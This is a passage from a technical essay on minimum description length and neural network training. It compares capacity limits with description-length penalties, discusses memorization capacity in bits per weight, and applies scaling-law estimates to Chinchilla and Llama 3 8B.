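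The measure is meant to tell whether fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a narrower task, teaches an ability or brings out one the model already had. In experiments that Donoway and colleagues summarize, teaching the model a skill such as multiplication beforehand cut the information needed for a later task roughly 10- to 100-fold. The later task was no simpler, but the sender and receiver now shared a starting network that already contained much of what the task required, and an online code does not count what they share.

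### Online codes inside the prompt

Next-token training also contains an online code within each sequence. A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues that this ability arises predictably from ordinary pretraining. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) argues that next-token training also favours in-context learners that fit simple models.

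Suppose a sequence lists inputs and answers for some task. To predict the tenth answer, the network can use the nine examples before it. It therefore acts as a learning algorithm, T, that fits a temporary model to the examples so far and holds it in the network's activations. The loss summed over the answers is the online code length of the examples under T. Training minimizes this sum over many sequences, so it favours a T whose temporary models predict well after few examples. By the MDL principle, such models should combine a good fit with a short description.

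Elmoznino and colleagues tested this by training two transformers with the same architecture. One predicted the answers to new inputs, and the other, the control, predicted answers that had already appeared in its context. The two generalized equally well when given many examples, but the first generalized better when given few, especially on harder tasks. When the task was to fit a curve to 15 noisy points, the control used high powers of x to follow the noise, while the first transformer stayed close to the true curve. Only the choice of query differed between the two, so this is strong evidence that predicting unseen items favours simpler temporary models.

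The argument does not extend to the permanent weights. A complete description of a dataset D needs the learning algorithm as well, so its Kolmogorov complexity K(D) satisfies, up to a constant,

K(D) ≤ L_online(D; T) + K(T),

and next-token training leaves out K(T). Training on many datasets stops T from memorizing just one of them, but it can still store a great deal. Imagine sequences of sums modulo one of twenty primes near 113, with the prime unstated. One network stores twenty answer tables, which take about 1.7 million bits. Another has a single algorithm with the prime as a variable. If both work out the prime from the examples equally fast, they have the same loss on every token, and next-token training is indifferent between them.

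A favourable objective also does not guarantee a good learner. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, a small network trained in the ordinary way on the examples overtook the in-context learner as the number of examples grew large. GPT-4 did worse on that task than a baseline that based its predictions only on how often each answer had occurred.

### Accounting for a cost and selecting by it

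Within a sequence, the gradient covers the whole online code length. Changing the weights changes how the network uses early examples to predict later ones, so a training step can lower the regret inside the sequence. Over the training run as a whole, each step covers only the current batch:

wᵢ = wᵢ₋₁ − η∇ℓᵢ(wᵢ₋₁),

where w stands for the weights, ℓᵢ for the loss on batch i and η for the step size. The bits for batch i are already in the total before the weights change. The step makes that batch, and data like it, easier to predict. It ignores how the change will affect the speed of later learning. Minimizing future regret would mean calculating how every later step depends on the present weights, which pretraining does not do.

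Runs A and B end with the same loss. If a two-part code used regret as the model's description length, the total would be 13,500 bits shorter for run A's final network than for run B's. But a training run follows one path, and nothing in it compares that path's regret with another's. Engineers make this comparison when they try several architectures or step sizes and keep the one whose loss falls fastest. Regret can therefore be a basis for selecting a training recipe, but not for selecting between two solutions within a run.

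The same holds for a network whose weights contain both a table and an algorithm that give identical predictions. Removing the table would not take the bits from which it was learned out of the total, nor would it lower the loss on any later item. The prospect of low regret also doesn't help gradient descent find an algorithm that becomes useful only when several parts are in place, whereas a heuristic that saves a fraction of a bit now provides a gradient immediately.

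Speed of learning could still affect what a network keeps. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020) studied weighted sums of predictions from several linear models, each of which predicts an item before training on it. They proved that the best weighting gives the most weight to the model with the lowest summed loss, provided that the models' errors are independent and their predictions are equally well aligned with the targets. This can fail when models have large, complementary biases. In a network that classified pictures of clothing, they found that training gave larger weights to the internal units that predicted better over the run, though they call this evidence preliminary.

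This result depends on every prediction being about an item the network has not yet trained on, which is true of single-epoch training. Unlike a memorized one-off item, a recurring pattern helps the network predict later items, so the gradient strengthens the parts of the network that pick it up early. This selection happens without a penalty term and favours whatever predicts new data soonest. It favours a compact algorithm only if gradient descent can learn that algorithm quickly.

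Marty and colleagues tested how closely the result resembles a two-part code. Their networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was small or large, and could use its shape, a colour that often matched the answer, or a set of watermarks. For each feature, the researchers measured the regret of a network that could learn only from that feature and added the code length of the labels. They then calculated how much data it would take for the feature with the lowest total to change. Networks with access to all the features switched at close to the predicted amounts (correlation 0.976). They relied on colour with little data and on shape with more. Where watermarks predicted the answer better than shape, networks given enough data stopped using shape and used a memorized list of watermarks instead.

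Ordinary training can thus select between features much as a two-part code would, but in these experiments the relevant criterion is how much data the same kind of network needs to learn each feature. This criterion favoured the colour shortcut when examples were scarce and did not prevent memorization when they were plentiful.

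## A hard limit and a price compared

A limit on a network's size and a penalty on its description length both discourage long models, but they can lead to different choices. With L(M) and L(D | M) as before, a hard limit of B bits poses a constrained problem:

minimize L(D | M) subject to L(M) ≤ B.

A penalty poses a different problem:

minimize L(D | M) + λL(M).

Here λ is the number of bits that each bit of model must save in the data to be worth including. The two-part code sets λ to 1, because a bit adds the same length to the message in either part. If the loss is averaged over n tokens, the equivalent λ is 1/n. With OPEN-1B's 400 billion tokens, one more bit of model would have to lower the average loss by only one 400-billionth of a bit.

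Pretraining has only the hard limit, B, which is the network's capacity, or the most information that training can store in its weights. For a real network, B has to be measured, but a made-up task can show how the two problems differ.

### One task under a limit

Suppose a task has 100 types of case, with frequencies proportional to 1/rank. The most common type then makes up 19.3% of all cases, the second 9.6% and the hundredth 0.2%. Each heuristic takes 20 bits to describe and covers one type, while a general rule takes 600 bits and covers them all. Covered cases take no bits to encode, and every uncovered case takes the same number of bits.

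The best list of k heuristics covers the k most common types, whose share of the cases is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100).

The denominator is about 5.187. Under a hard limit, the best solutions are as follows.

| Limit in bits | Best solution | Cases covered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 heuristics | 44.0% |
| 200 | 10 heuristics | 56.5% |
| 500 | 25 heuristics | 73.6% |
| 580 | 29 heuristics | 76.4% |
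| 600 to 1,999 | the rule | 100% |
| 2,000 or more | the rule or all 100 heuristics | 100% |

Below 600 bits the rule does not fit, however much data it would cover. At 600 bits it replaces the whole list at once. Up to 1,999 bits it is the only solution that covers everything, because the full list needs 2,000. From 2,000 bits on, the rule and the full list both reach zero loss within the limit, so both solve the constrained problem equally well.

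### The price that a limit implies

Suppose the data take 5,000 bits to encode when no case is covered. With a limit of 200 bits, the ten heuristics reduce this to 2,177 bits. An eleventh would need 20 more bits of capacity and would save another 88 bits of data code, or 4.4 bits per bit of capacity. This ratio is the marginal value of capacity. Economists call this kind of marginal value a shadow price. For a firm with a fixed supply of a raw material, it is the most the firm should pay for one more unit.

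The method of Lagrange multipliers uses this marginal value to replace the limit with a price, which is a penalty added to the loss for each bit used. At a price below the marginal value, the best solution uses more than B bits, and at a price above it, fewer. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives convexity as the condition under which the two problems share a solution. For a curve of loss against capacity, convexity means that each added bit reduces the loss by no more than the bit before it. The solution under the limit is then also a solution at a price equal to the marginal value. If the limit is slack, extra capacity would not reduce the loss, so the implied price is zero.

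The same reasoning describes how a network should divide limited capacity among many features. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) studied a small network with more input features than neurons. They measured capacity in fractions of a dimension, not in bits, but the reasoning does not depend on the unit. At the lowest loss, every partly represented feature has the same marginal value, λ. Features whose marginal value is above λ even when fully represented get a whole dimension each, and features whose marginal value starts below λ get none.

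The division's sharpness depends on the features' kurtosis, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare, large values. In the model, when kurtosis is 9, features with importance above λ get a full dimension, those between λ/4 and λ get a fraction, and the rest get nothing. When it is 3 or less, as for a bell curve, returns no longer diminish and every feature gets a full dimension or none.

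The price implied by a hard limit falls as networks grow. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) solves a similar allocation problem with more features than neurons, where a feature's importance falls with its rank r as r^(−β), with β greater than 1. For N neurons, the best allocation covers features up to a cutoff rank that grows as N^(1/β). The price is proportional to the importance of the feature at the cutoff, so it falls roughly as 1/N. In the two-part code, the price stays at one bit per bit whatever the size of the network.

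Both models describe the best possible allocation, which training may not find. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) distinguishes a selective learner, which stores some facts and guesses the rest, from one that must fit every fact it has seen into the same B bits. Seeing more facts never raises the selective learner's error, but it can make the other learner's error over all facts fall and then rise.

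Real training appears to lie somewhere in between. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) found that networks learn tasks in order of frequency, which is consistent with a falling marginal value. But when a task's examples came in widely spaced bunches, with its overall frequency unchanged, the loss on it got worse. The paper's explanation is that in a small network, updates from common tasks undo what the network has learned about a rare one before the next examples arrive. Whether a task gets capacity therefore does not depend only on how much learning it would reduce the loss.

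In the example, the marginal value also does not fall steadily. With 5,000 bits of data, it drops from 48 bits per bit for the first heuristic to 1.7 for the twenty-ninth. Then 20 more bits make room for the rule, which removes the remaining 1,181 bits of data and so saves 59 bits per bit. After that, the marginal value is zero.

So the limit is slack from 600 bits upwards, and its implied price is zero throughout the range where only the rule covers everything. At a price of zero, the rule and the full list would tie. The limit separates them by making the full list impossible, and no marginal value captures that effect.

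### The two-part code on the same task

With a penalty weight of one, a heuristic belongs in the model if it saves more than 20 bits of data. The rule belongs there if the best list of heuristics totals more than 600 bits. The totals below include both the model and the data it doesn't cover.

| Model | Total when uncovered data take 500 bits | Total when uncovered data take 5,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
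| Nothing | 500 | 5,000 |
| Best list of heuristics | 379 (4 heuristics) | 1,662 (48 heuristics) |
| All 100 heuristics | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| The rule | 600 | 600 |

The rule loses in the first column and wins easily in the second. Let C be the number of bits needed to encode the data with no case covered. Near the crossing point, the best list has eight heuristics, which take 160 bits and leave 47.6% of the cases uncovered. Setting 160 + 0.476C equal to 600 gives a C of about 924 bits. Above that, the two-part code is shorter with the rule, however large the network is. At OPEN-1B's final loss of 3.7 bits per token, 924 bits encode about 250 tokens, so a rule of this size would not have to come up often to be worth its description.

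The limit can also favour the rule when the two-part code does not. If C is 500 bits and the limit is 1,000, the constrained problem selects the rule because it has the lowest loss and its 600-bit description isn't penalised. The two-part code selects four heuristics that cover 40% of the cases, because with so little data the longer model isn't worth describing.

A penalty on description length can also be combined with a limit on something else, such as running time. Finzi and colleagues minimize the two-part total over only those programs that run within a fixed time. They call the length of the best program's description the data's epiplexity, and the remaining code length its time-bounded entropy. Random noise has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, since a very short program that predicts every outcome with equal probability does as well as any other. If the general rule in the example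 took longer to run than the time allowed, the best list of heuristics would have the lowest total no matter how much data there was.

### The structure function

Solving the constrained problem at every possible limit gives a curve, and Kolmogorov proposed studying such a curve in 1974. In his version, a model is a finite set S of strings that includes the data x. A receiver who knows the set needs log₂|S| more bits to identify x, where |S| is the number of strings in it. The structure function is

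h(α) = min { log₂|S| : x is in S and K(S) ≤ α },

where K(S) is the set's Kolmogorov complexity. In other words, h(α) is the best fit that any model of at most α bits can achieve.

For a typical sequence of 1,000 coin flips with 700 heads, the set of all 1,000-flip sequences has a very short description but leaves 1,000 bits to send. The set of sequences with exactly 700 heads needs at most about 10 more bits to describe and leaves 876. The sequence has no other regularity, so a longer model can only record parts of the sequence itself. Each added bit of model then saves about one bit of data, until the set contains only that sequence and no data is left to send.

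Vereshchagin and Vitányi show in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* that this pattern is general. A model and an index into it together make up a program for x, so their total length cannot fall below K(x) by more than a constant, and the curve must stay on or above the line K(x) − α. The shortest model at which the curve reaches this line contains all the meaningful information in x, and anything a longer model adds is noise. If nothing restricts the model, the best fit is the set that contains only x, just as the best-fitting Markov chain for a sequence of digits was the one that had memorized it.

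Before it reaches the line, the curve can have almost any shape. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that any curve that falls by at least one bit for each bit added to the model is the structure function of some data, to within a small logarithmic error. A tiny increase in the model's length can therefore turn a poor fit into a perfect one. The mathematics of description length does not guarantee diminishing returns, though they are common in simple models of learning.

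The structure function cannot be computed in general, so Kolpakov (2025), in *Loss-Complexity Landscape and Model Structure Functions*, replaces Kolmogorov complexity with any computable measure of complexity. One such measure assigns 20 bits to a heuristic and 600 to the rule. With 5,000 bits of data, the example's curve starts at 5,000, falls to 2,177 at 200 bits and 1,181 at 580, and drops to zero at 600.

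### Solutions that no price selects

A penalty with weight λ selects the point where a straight line of slope −λ, raised from below, first touches such a curve. This point always lies on the curve's lower convex hull, which has the shape of a string pulled tight beneath the curve. A hard limit selects the best solution that fits within it, even if that solution lies well above the hull.

In the example, the string runs through the lists of up to eight heuristics and then goes straight to the rule. Kolpakov gives a formula for the price at which one model replaces another, the difference in loss divided by the difference in complexity. Eight heuristics leave 2,380 bits of data and the rule leaves none, while their lengths are 160 and 600 bits, so the changeover comes at

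2,380 / 440 = 5.4 bits per bit.

The rule is the best solution when the penalty coefficient is below 5.4, which includes the two-part code's coefficient of 1. Between 5.4 and 6.0, the best solution is the list of eight. Above 6.0, the list gets shorter as the coefficient rises, and above 48.2 the model is empty.

So no per-bit penalty selects the ten heuristics that are best under a 200-bit limit. Even the penalty implied by that limit, 4.4 bits per bit of description, does not select them. At that rate, the ten heuristics total 3,057 bits (880 for the penalty and 2,177 for the remaining data), while the rule totals 2,640. No penalty selects any other list of nine to 29 heuristics either.

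Work on allocating budgets identified this gap long ago. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* calls the method of prices "fail-safe" because it may miss some solutions, but any solution it finds is a true one. If a model M has the lowest total at some price, no model of the same length or shorter can have a lower loss, because its total would then be lower than M's. M is therefore also the best model under a limit equal to its own length. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* showed that in yes-or-no budget problems, where a project gets all its money or none, prices find an optimal solution only if it is a corner of the convex set that the budget equations define. A rule that is useless until all 600 bits are in place is a project of this kind.

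Soussen, Idier and colleagues (2014), in *Homotopy based algorithms for ℓ₀-regularized least-squares*, studied how to fit signals with as few nonzero parameters as possible. They found that limiting the number of nonzero parameters and penalizing each one gave different sets of solutions. Following standard terminology, they call a solution "supported" if some penalty size selects it and "non-supported" if only a limit does.

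Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which a penalty can't produce most of the solutions that a hard limit can. The problem is to minimize cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit. For any limit between 0 and 1, the solution is the x at which sin x equals the limit. Suppose the objective is instead cos x plus a coefficient times sin x. Every coefficient below 1 then gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and every coefficient above 1 gives x = 0, where sin x is lower than the limit requires. A coefficient of exactly 1 makes x = 0 and x = π/2 equally good, and both are better than any x between them.

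A straight stretch in a trade-off curve is enough to keep a penalty from selecting every point on it. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) examines a method that compresses an input while keeping the information it carries about some output. If the input fully determines the output, the best trade-off between information kept about the input and information kept about the output is a straight line up to a corner. The corner is optimal at every penalty strength from 0 to 1, so varying the strength doesn't trace out the points along the line.

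Kolpakov states that limits and prices recover each other exactly, but this holds only where the curve of loss against the limit is convex. In the example, the true loss at a limit of 580 bits is 1,181 bits, but the value reconstructed from prices is 108 bits, which is the height of the curve's lower convex envelope at that limit.

Ramirez and colleagues regard the gap as a reason to prefer limits when a network has to meet a fixed requirement. They add that a penalty is an awkward way to reach a chosen level. They needed seven complete training runs to find a penalty strength that set at least half of a network's weights to zero. A method that adjusts the penalty strength during training can do the same in one run, by raising it while the network breaks the limit and lowering it when there is slack.

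For finding compact algorithms, though, the gap favours a penalty. In the example, the penalty skips the long lists of heuristics and selects the rule. A hard limit can produce a list of ten heuristics, or 29, because it excludes a slightly larger model however well that model would perform.

### What fills the spare capacity

Once a network has room for everything that helps it predict, a limit on its weights no longer forces it to compress, but a description-length penalty still can. Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, study the penalized problem for labelled data and find that memorization starts when the penalty falls to one bit of loss per bit of model. Capturing shared structure lowers the loss by more than one bit per bit of model. After that, the model can lower the loss further only by storing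 the leftover labels one by one, which saves exactly one bit per bit. Random labels have no shared structure, so at any penalty above one the best model ignores the inputs.

With a penalty weight of exactly one, memorizing noise leaves the total description length unchanged. A 133-bit serial number that appears once adds 133 bits to the model and saves 133 bits of data. Achille and colleagues break the tie by choosing the shortest of the best models. A slightly higher weight would also break it, but might exclude structure that shortens the total only slightly. Under a hard limit with room to spare, the constrained problem favours storing the number, because doing so lowers the final model's loss on the training data. In single-epoch pretraining, storing an item lowers later training losses only if the item recurs.

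Recurring facts change where the example's window ends. If the task also includes 3,000 bits of patternless facts, each appearing three times in the data, every bit used to store them shortens the encoded data by three bits. With a limit of 2,600 bits, a network that uses the rule has 2,000 bits left for facts, and 3,000 bits of data remain to encode. A network that uses the full list of heuristics has only 600 bits left for facts, and 7,200 bits of data remain. Replacing the list with the rule frees 1,400 bits for facts, which reduces the remaining data by 4,200 bits.

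Here the limit acts like a penalty weight of three, so it favours the rule more strongly than the two-part code does. The window now runs from 600 bits to just under 5,000, the capacity needed to store the full list and all the facts. A limit can therefore select a compact rule even when capacity is well above what the list alone needs, provided that the list would take up space needed for other useful information. For a language model, how far this effect extends depends on how much recurring material its training text contains relative to what its weights can hold.

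*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) describes the same competition in terms of information. The weights can hold no more information about random facts than their total information minus the information they hold about general structure. The paper argues that the weights encode structure first because frequent patterns lower the loss most. This is right when a network can learn the structure in small pieces that each lower the loss, but it doesn't follow for a rule that needs 600 bits at once when the limit is 500.

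*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) recommends keeping a flexible model and adding a preference for simple solutions, instead of restricting what the model can represent. Ramirez and colleagues' argument for limits is compatible with this, since they accept penalties where simplicity is preferred but not required. In the example, a penalty coefficient of one selects the rule and the recurring facts whether the network has room for 4,000 bits or 4 million.

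A limit of 10,000 bits would have no such effect. The rule, the full list and all the facts together take 5,600 bits, leaving 4,400 unused. Deleting the list would shorten the two-part total by 2,000 bits but would not change the loss.

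## When the limit on weights binds

The limits in the example were in bits, but engineers choose a number of weights. To tell whether the limit on a real network is tight, we need to know how many bits a weight can store. File size gives only an upper bound. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) instead measures capacity by experiment, defining it as the most information about its training data that a given training procedure can put into a network, over all possible datasets.

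### Filling a network with random strings

Researchers cannot measure this maximum with ordinary text, because a model that gives the right value for 2 to the power of 100 may have memorized the digits or calculated them. Morris and colleagues therefore distinguish unintended memorization, which is information about the particular training examples, from generalization, which is information about the process that generates such examples. Random strings have no patterns to generalize, so any saving over a uniform code must come from memorization.

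Each of their strings has 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704. After training a model on a set of strings, the researchers add up its loss on them and subtract the sum from the strings' total length in bits. If the loss on one string is 100 bits, the model has stored 604 bits of it. They then repeat the procedure with larger sets. A model memorizes small sets completely, but beyond a certain set size the total number of bits it stores stops rising. This maximum is the model's capacity.

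For networks with 100,000 to 20 million weights, the plateau was roughly proportional to the number of weights, at about 3.6 bits each. One network with 6.86 million weights stored 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 complete strings. Across sixteen combinations of depth and width, storage ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per weight. These networks used 16-bit weights. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

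The method gives a lower bound on capacity, because gradient descent may miss weights that would store more, and training can end too early. One model stored about 3.6 million bits when trained on smaller sets of strings, but only 2.0 million when trained on a set of 8 million strings. Training had covered each string in the larger set only about 250 times, and Morris and colleagues expect that more training would have narrowed the gap.

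### Why the estimates differ

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) had earlier measured the limit using facts instead of strings. The facts came from biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. These details amount to 47.6 bits per person. With names included, a million people come to about 55 million bits, and a network of some 30 million weights could learn them all. The limit was about 2 bits per weight when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit at 100 times. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not lower the limit, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per weight.

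Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter arises because the two studies counted different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the loss on names and facts, which excludes anything their networks stored about the wording of the sentences, while Morris and colleagues counted every token of their random strings. The number of exposures also differs greatly, since Morris and colleagues' schedule would present each string in a set of 35,700 about 57,000 times.

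But more exposures alone do not close the gap. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn a whole set of random facts, using up to 40,000 exposures and carefully tuned training settings. For their six largest sets, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight. A single wrong answer disqualified a network, which is a stricter criterion than that of Morris and colleagues, who give credit for partly memorized strings.

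Basareh and colleagues found that the number of facts a transformer can memorize grows exponentially with its width. This is compatible with a limit of a few bits per weight, because the number of weights also grows with the number of facts. They gave every person or thing in the data its own token, and the model has a table that holds a vector for each token. In their largest experiment, this table contained 99% of the weights. The facts came to about 700,000 bits, so the other 4,617 weights would have had to store over 150 bits each to contain them. Most of the information must therefore be in the table.

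Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) measured 0.5 to 1 bit per weight in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, the lowest recent figure. They also used random strings, but made each string's frequency proportional to 1/rank, so some appeared far more often than others. This is closer to real text, where most facts are rare. Allen-Zhu and Li found that networks store even less knowledge about rare facts when junk data competes with them. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, networks given 100 exposures to the useful knowledge stored a twentieth as much of it as they did without junk. Putting a special token in front of the useful text raised this to half.

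Capacity therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the network. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits per weight as the plausible range and uses that range to estimate the size of models whose size is undisclosed. At 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, a network of 8 billion weights could store between 16 and 29 billion bits after thorough training, though ordinary pretraining probably achieves less for rare material.

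### Text beyond the limit

Morris and colleagues then replaced the random strings with 64-token passages from the web, after removing duplicates. A network can save bits on this text both by learning English and by memorizing passages. To separate the two, they compared each network with an "oracle", a larger model trained on much more text. A passage counts as memorized to the extent that the smaller network predicts it better than the oracle does.

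As Morris and colleagues enlarged the training set, the total amount memorized rose until it approached the network's capacity, and then it fell. The loss on new text rose as the size of the training set approached that capacity and fell rapidly beyond that point. They mention the possible explanation that a network with no room to store passages one by one has to share information between them. For the largest training sets, the networks reproduced the endings of training passages no more often than those of passages they had never seen.

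This is the most direct sign so far that a limit on weights can replace memorization with something more general. It is weaker than it looks because the experiments varied the amount of text while holding each network's size fixed, and more text also provides more evidence about English, which would help a network of any size. Part of the fall also comes from the measure, since a small network that has to fit more text will beat the oracle on fewer passages. These networks were also trained on the same passages thousands of times, so memorizing a passage lowered their training loss. In single-epoch pretraining, memorizing text that appears only once has no such benefit.

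A network with 20 million weights, trained on more text than it could store, could still reproduce a Japanese passage when given its first token. Seventeen of its twenty most memorized passages contained text in languages other than English. So a network that has reached its storage limit still memorizes some passages whole, particularly those that knowledge of English does little to predict.

A network can also store an item it has seen only once. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks on 100,000 random strings and then switched to a new set. The networks needed fewer presentations to learn the new strings than they had needed for the original ones, and the largest one-layer network memorized some new strings after a single presentation. Training on the new strings also erased its memory of the original set. In a long single-epoch run, items that appear only once may therefore take up capacity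 until later training overwrites them.

Basareh and colleagues tested more cleanly whether a tight limit makes networks exploit regularities, by searching for the smallest network that could fit the data. They used both random facts and facts with a pattern. In one patterned set, every relation worked both ways, as "sibling of" does. In another, one relation followed from two others, as a mother's parent is a grandparent. A network that exploits these patterns has less to store. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, patterned facts needed networks as wide as random facts did. When they also tuned weight decay and how the learning rate falls over time, sets of 360 or more patterned facts fitted into smaller networks. So the limit alone did not make the networks use the patterns. The experiment does not show which of the additional settings mattered, because they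 changed together.

### Data size and structure

Whether a limit on weights binds depends on how much structure the network could learn from its data and reuse. OPEN-1B's training text takes about 1.5 trillion bits to encode, hundreds of times what its 1.61 billion weights could store. The limit would therefore bind if the network had to memorize the text, but most of those bits encode unpredictable details, such as which of several suitable words a writer chose.

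Epiplexity measures this quantity as the length of the model in the best two-part code under a fixed computing budget. To estimate it, Finzi and colleagues train networks of different sizes for different lengths of time. They use each run's regret, the area between its loss curve and its final loss, as the length of the model. The estimate is the regret of the run with the shortest two-part code within the budget. These estimates were usually several times larger than those from requential coding, which transmits the trained network explicitly, but the two methods ranked datasets similarly.

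Cellular automata illustrate what epiplexity measures. Each is a row of black and white cells, and at every step a rule sets each cell's new colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so naming one takes 8 bits. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. With rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, the loss quickly fell to its minimum and the estimated epiplexity was low. Rule 30 produces rows that look random to a network with limited computation. The loss never fell, so epiplexity was again low, although the data took many bits to encode. With rule 54, which produces moving shapes that collide and interact, the loss kept falling slowly and epiplexity was high.

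A computer with unlimited resources could predict all three by applying the 8-bit rule 48 times. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that wrote out the intermediate rows. At small computing budgets the direct networks did better, and their descriptions grew longer as they learned more about the shapes and collisions. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, with a much shorter description. The smaller budgets had not allowed a network to learn and run this compact algorithm.

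Among three kinds of natural data compared at the same computing budget, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small photographs. Over 99% of the information in the photographs was unpredictable. Extrapolations to a trillion tokens also put text above images. Video had less structure than images of the same resolution, probably because successive frames repeat so much. Two datasets with the same number of tokens can therefore require very different model capacities.

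### What one more weight would save

Whether a limit binds depends on what a slightly larger network would achieve. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many training runs, give an estimate. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used one to choose the size of a language model called Chinchilla. It predicts the loss from the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

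L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. A/N^α is the loss due to having too few weights, and B/D^β the loss due to having too little data. Differentiating with respect to N shows that one more weight lowers the loss by αA/N^(α+1) per token. Multiplying by D gives the saving over the whole training text, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits:

D·α·A / (N^(α+1)·ln 2).

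This equals α times the number of tokens per weight times the bits per token lost to having too few weights. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the formula to 245 of the original measurements and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 477.82, α = 0.3473, B = 2,143.62 and β = 0.3672. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per weight. With these constants, its limited size costs it 0.118 bits per token, so one more weight would save

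0.3473 × 20 × 0.118 = 0.82 bits.

Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per weight. Its limited size adds 0.251 bits per token to its loss, and one more weight would reduce the total loss over the training tokens by about 163 bits. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants give nearly the same answers, 0.8 and 160.

The same fit yields an estimate of the structure in the training text. Finzi and colleagues show that the area above the final loss is about

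β·B·D^(1−β) / ((1−β)·ln 2) bits.

| | Chinchilla | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at 2 to 3.6 bits per weight | 140 to 252 billion bits | 16 to 29 billion bits |
| Code length of the training text | 4.0 trillion bits | 44 trillion bits |
| Structure in the training text | 87 billion bits | 390 billion bits |
| Saving from one more weight | 0.8 bits | 163 bits |
| Saving per bit of capacity | 0.2 to 0.4 bits | 45 to 82 bits |

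Both networks are far too small to store the raw text. Chinchilla has more than enough room for the estimated structure, but Llama 3 8B does not. The structure estimate for Llama 3 8B is three times the size of its weight file, so the network cannot be storing that much. Finzi and colleagues interpret the formula as the amount of structure an arbitrarily large network would extract from the same amount of text. Their loss-curve estimates tend to be several times too high, but this one would have to be at least 13 times too high for the structure to fit in Llama 3 8B.

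We can also compare the bits that one more weight would save with the bits needed to store it. Another weight for Chinchilla would save less than one bit and take 16 bits in the file. Even if we count only the 2 to 3.6 bits it can hold, it would take more bits than it saves. At 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, a two-part code for the same text would be shortest with a network of 23 to 36 billion weights. For Llama 3 8B, another weight would save 163 bits, about ten times the 16 bits needed to store it, and a two-part code would be shortest with about 45 billion weights even at 16 bits each. One weight can save this much because a stored regularity saves bits every time it recurs in 15 trillion tokens.

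Chinchilla's size was meant to give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training computation, while small models trained for a long time, such as Llama 3 8B, are popular because they are cheap to run. Engineers did not choose either size by code length. In this formula, every added weight lowers the loss, so any limit on weights binds at least slightly. Chinchilla's limit binds loosely, with an implied penalty below the two-part code's one bit per bit. The limit on Llama 3 8B binds tightly, with an implied penalty of 45 to 82 bits per bit.

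### How far to trust the calculation

The calculation extrapolates a fit well beyond its data. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs used at most about 16 billion weights and 500 billion tokens, so Llama 3 8B was trained on thirty times as much text as the longest of them. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) addresses this problem, and Llama 3 8B's ratio of 1,875 tokens per weight is extreme.

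The constants are uncertain. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which starts a search from each of 4,500 combinations of constants and keeps the result with the smallest error. Its subtitle refers to the Rashomon effect, in which quite different models fit the same data about equally well. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* calls the two-variable fit relatively poor and recommends more flexible regression methods. In its separate fits for each network size, the exponent for data ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, whereas the formula assumes a single value. There were too few measurements to do the same for the effect of network size at a fixed amount of data, which is the curve whose slope gives the value of one more weight.

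The formula also adds the two shortages, which assumes that a small network loses the same amount per token however long it trains. *Skaling* (2026) tested an alternative in which the effects of size and data interact. On one collection of training runs, this alternative reduced prediction error by about two thirds for larger networks and by more than half for longer training. It hardly helped with the most distant predictions.

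The kind of text matters at least as much. A fit to computer code in *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) has A = 534.374 and α = 0.4853. If Chinchilla and Llama 3 8B had trained on that code, one more weight would have saved about 0.04 bits for Chinchilla and 11 bits for Llama 3 8B. The gap between the two models remains large, and 11 bits is still more than a weight can store, but it is less than the 16 bits a weight takes up in a file.

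Additional weights do more than store information. A larger network also performs more computation on each token and often learns faster. Nguyen and colleagues found that larger networks needed fewer presentations to memorize a random string, even though such strings contain no structure to exploit. Some of the 163 bits would therefore come from better processing and faster learning, so the implied figure of 45 to 82 is probably too high for storage alone.

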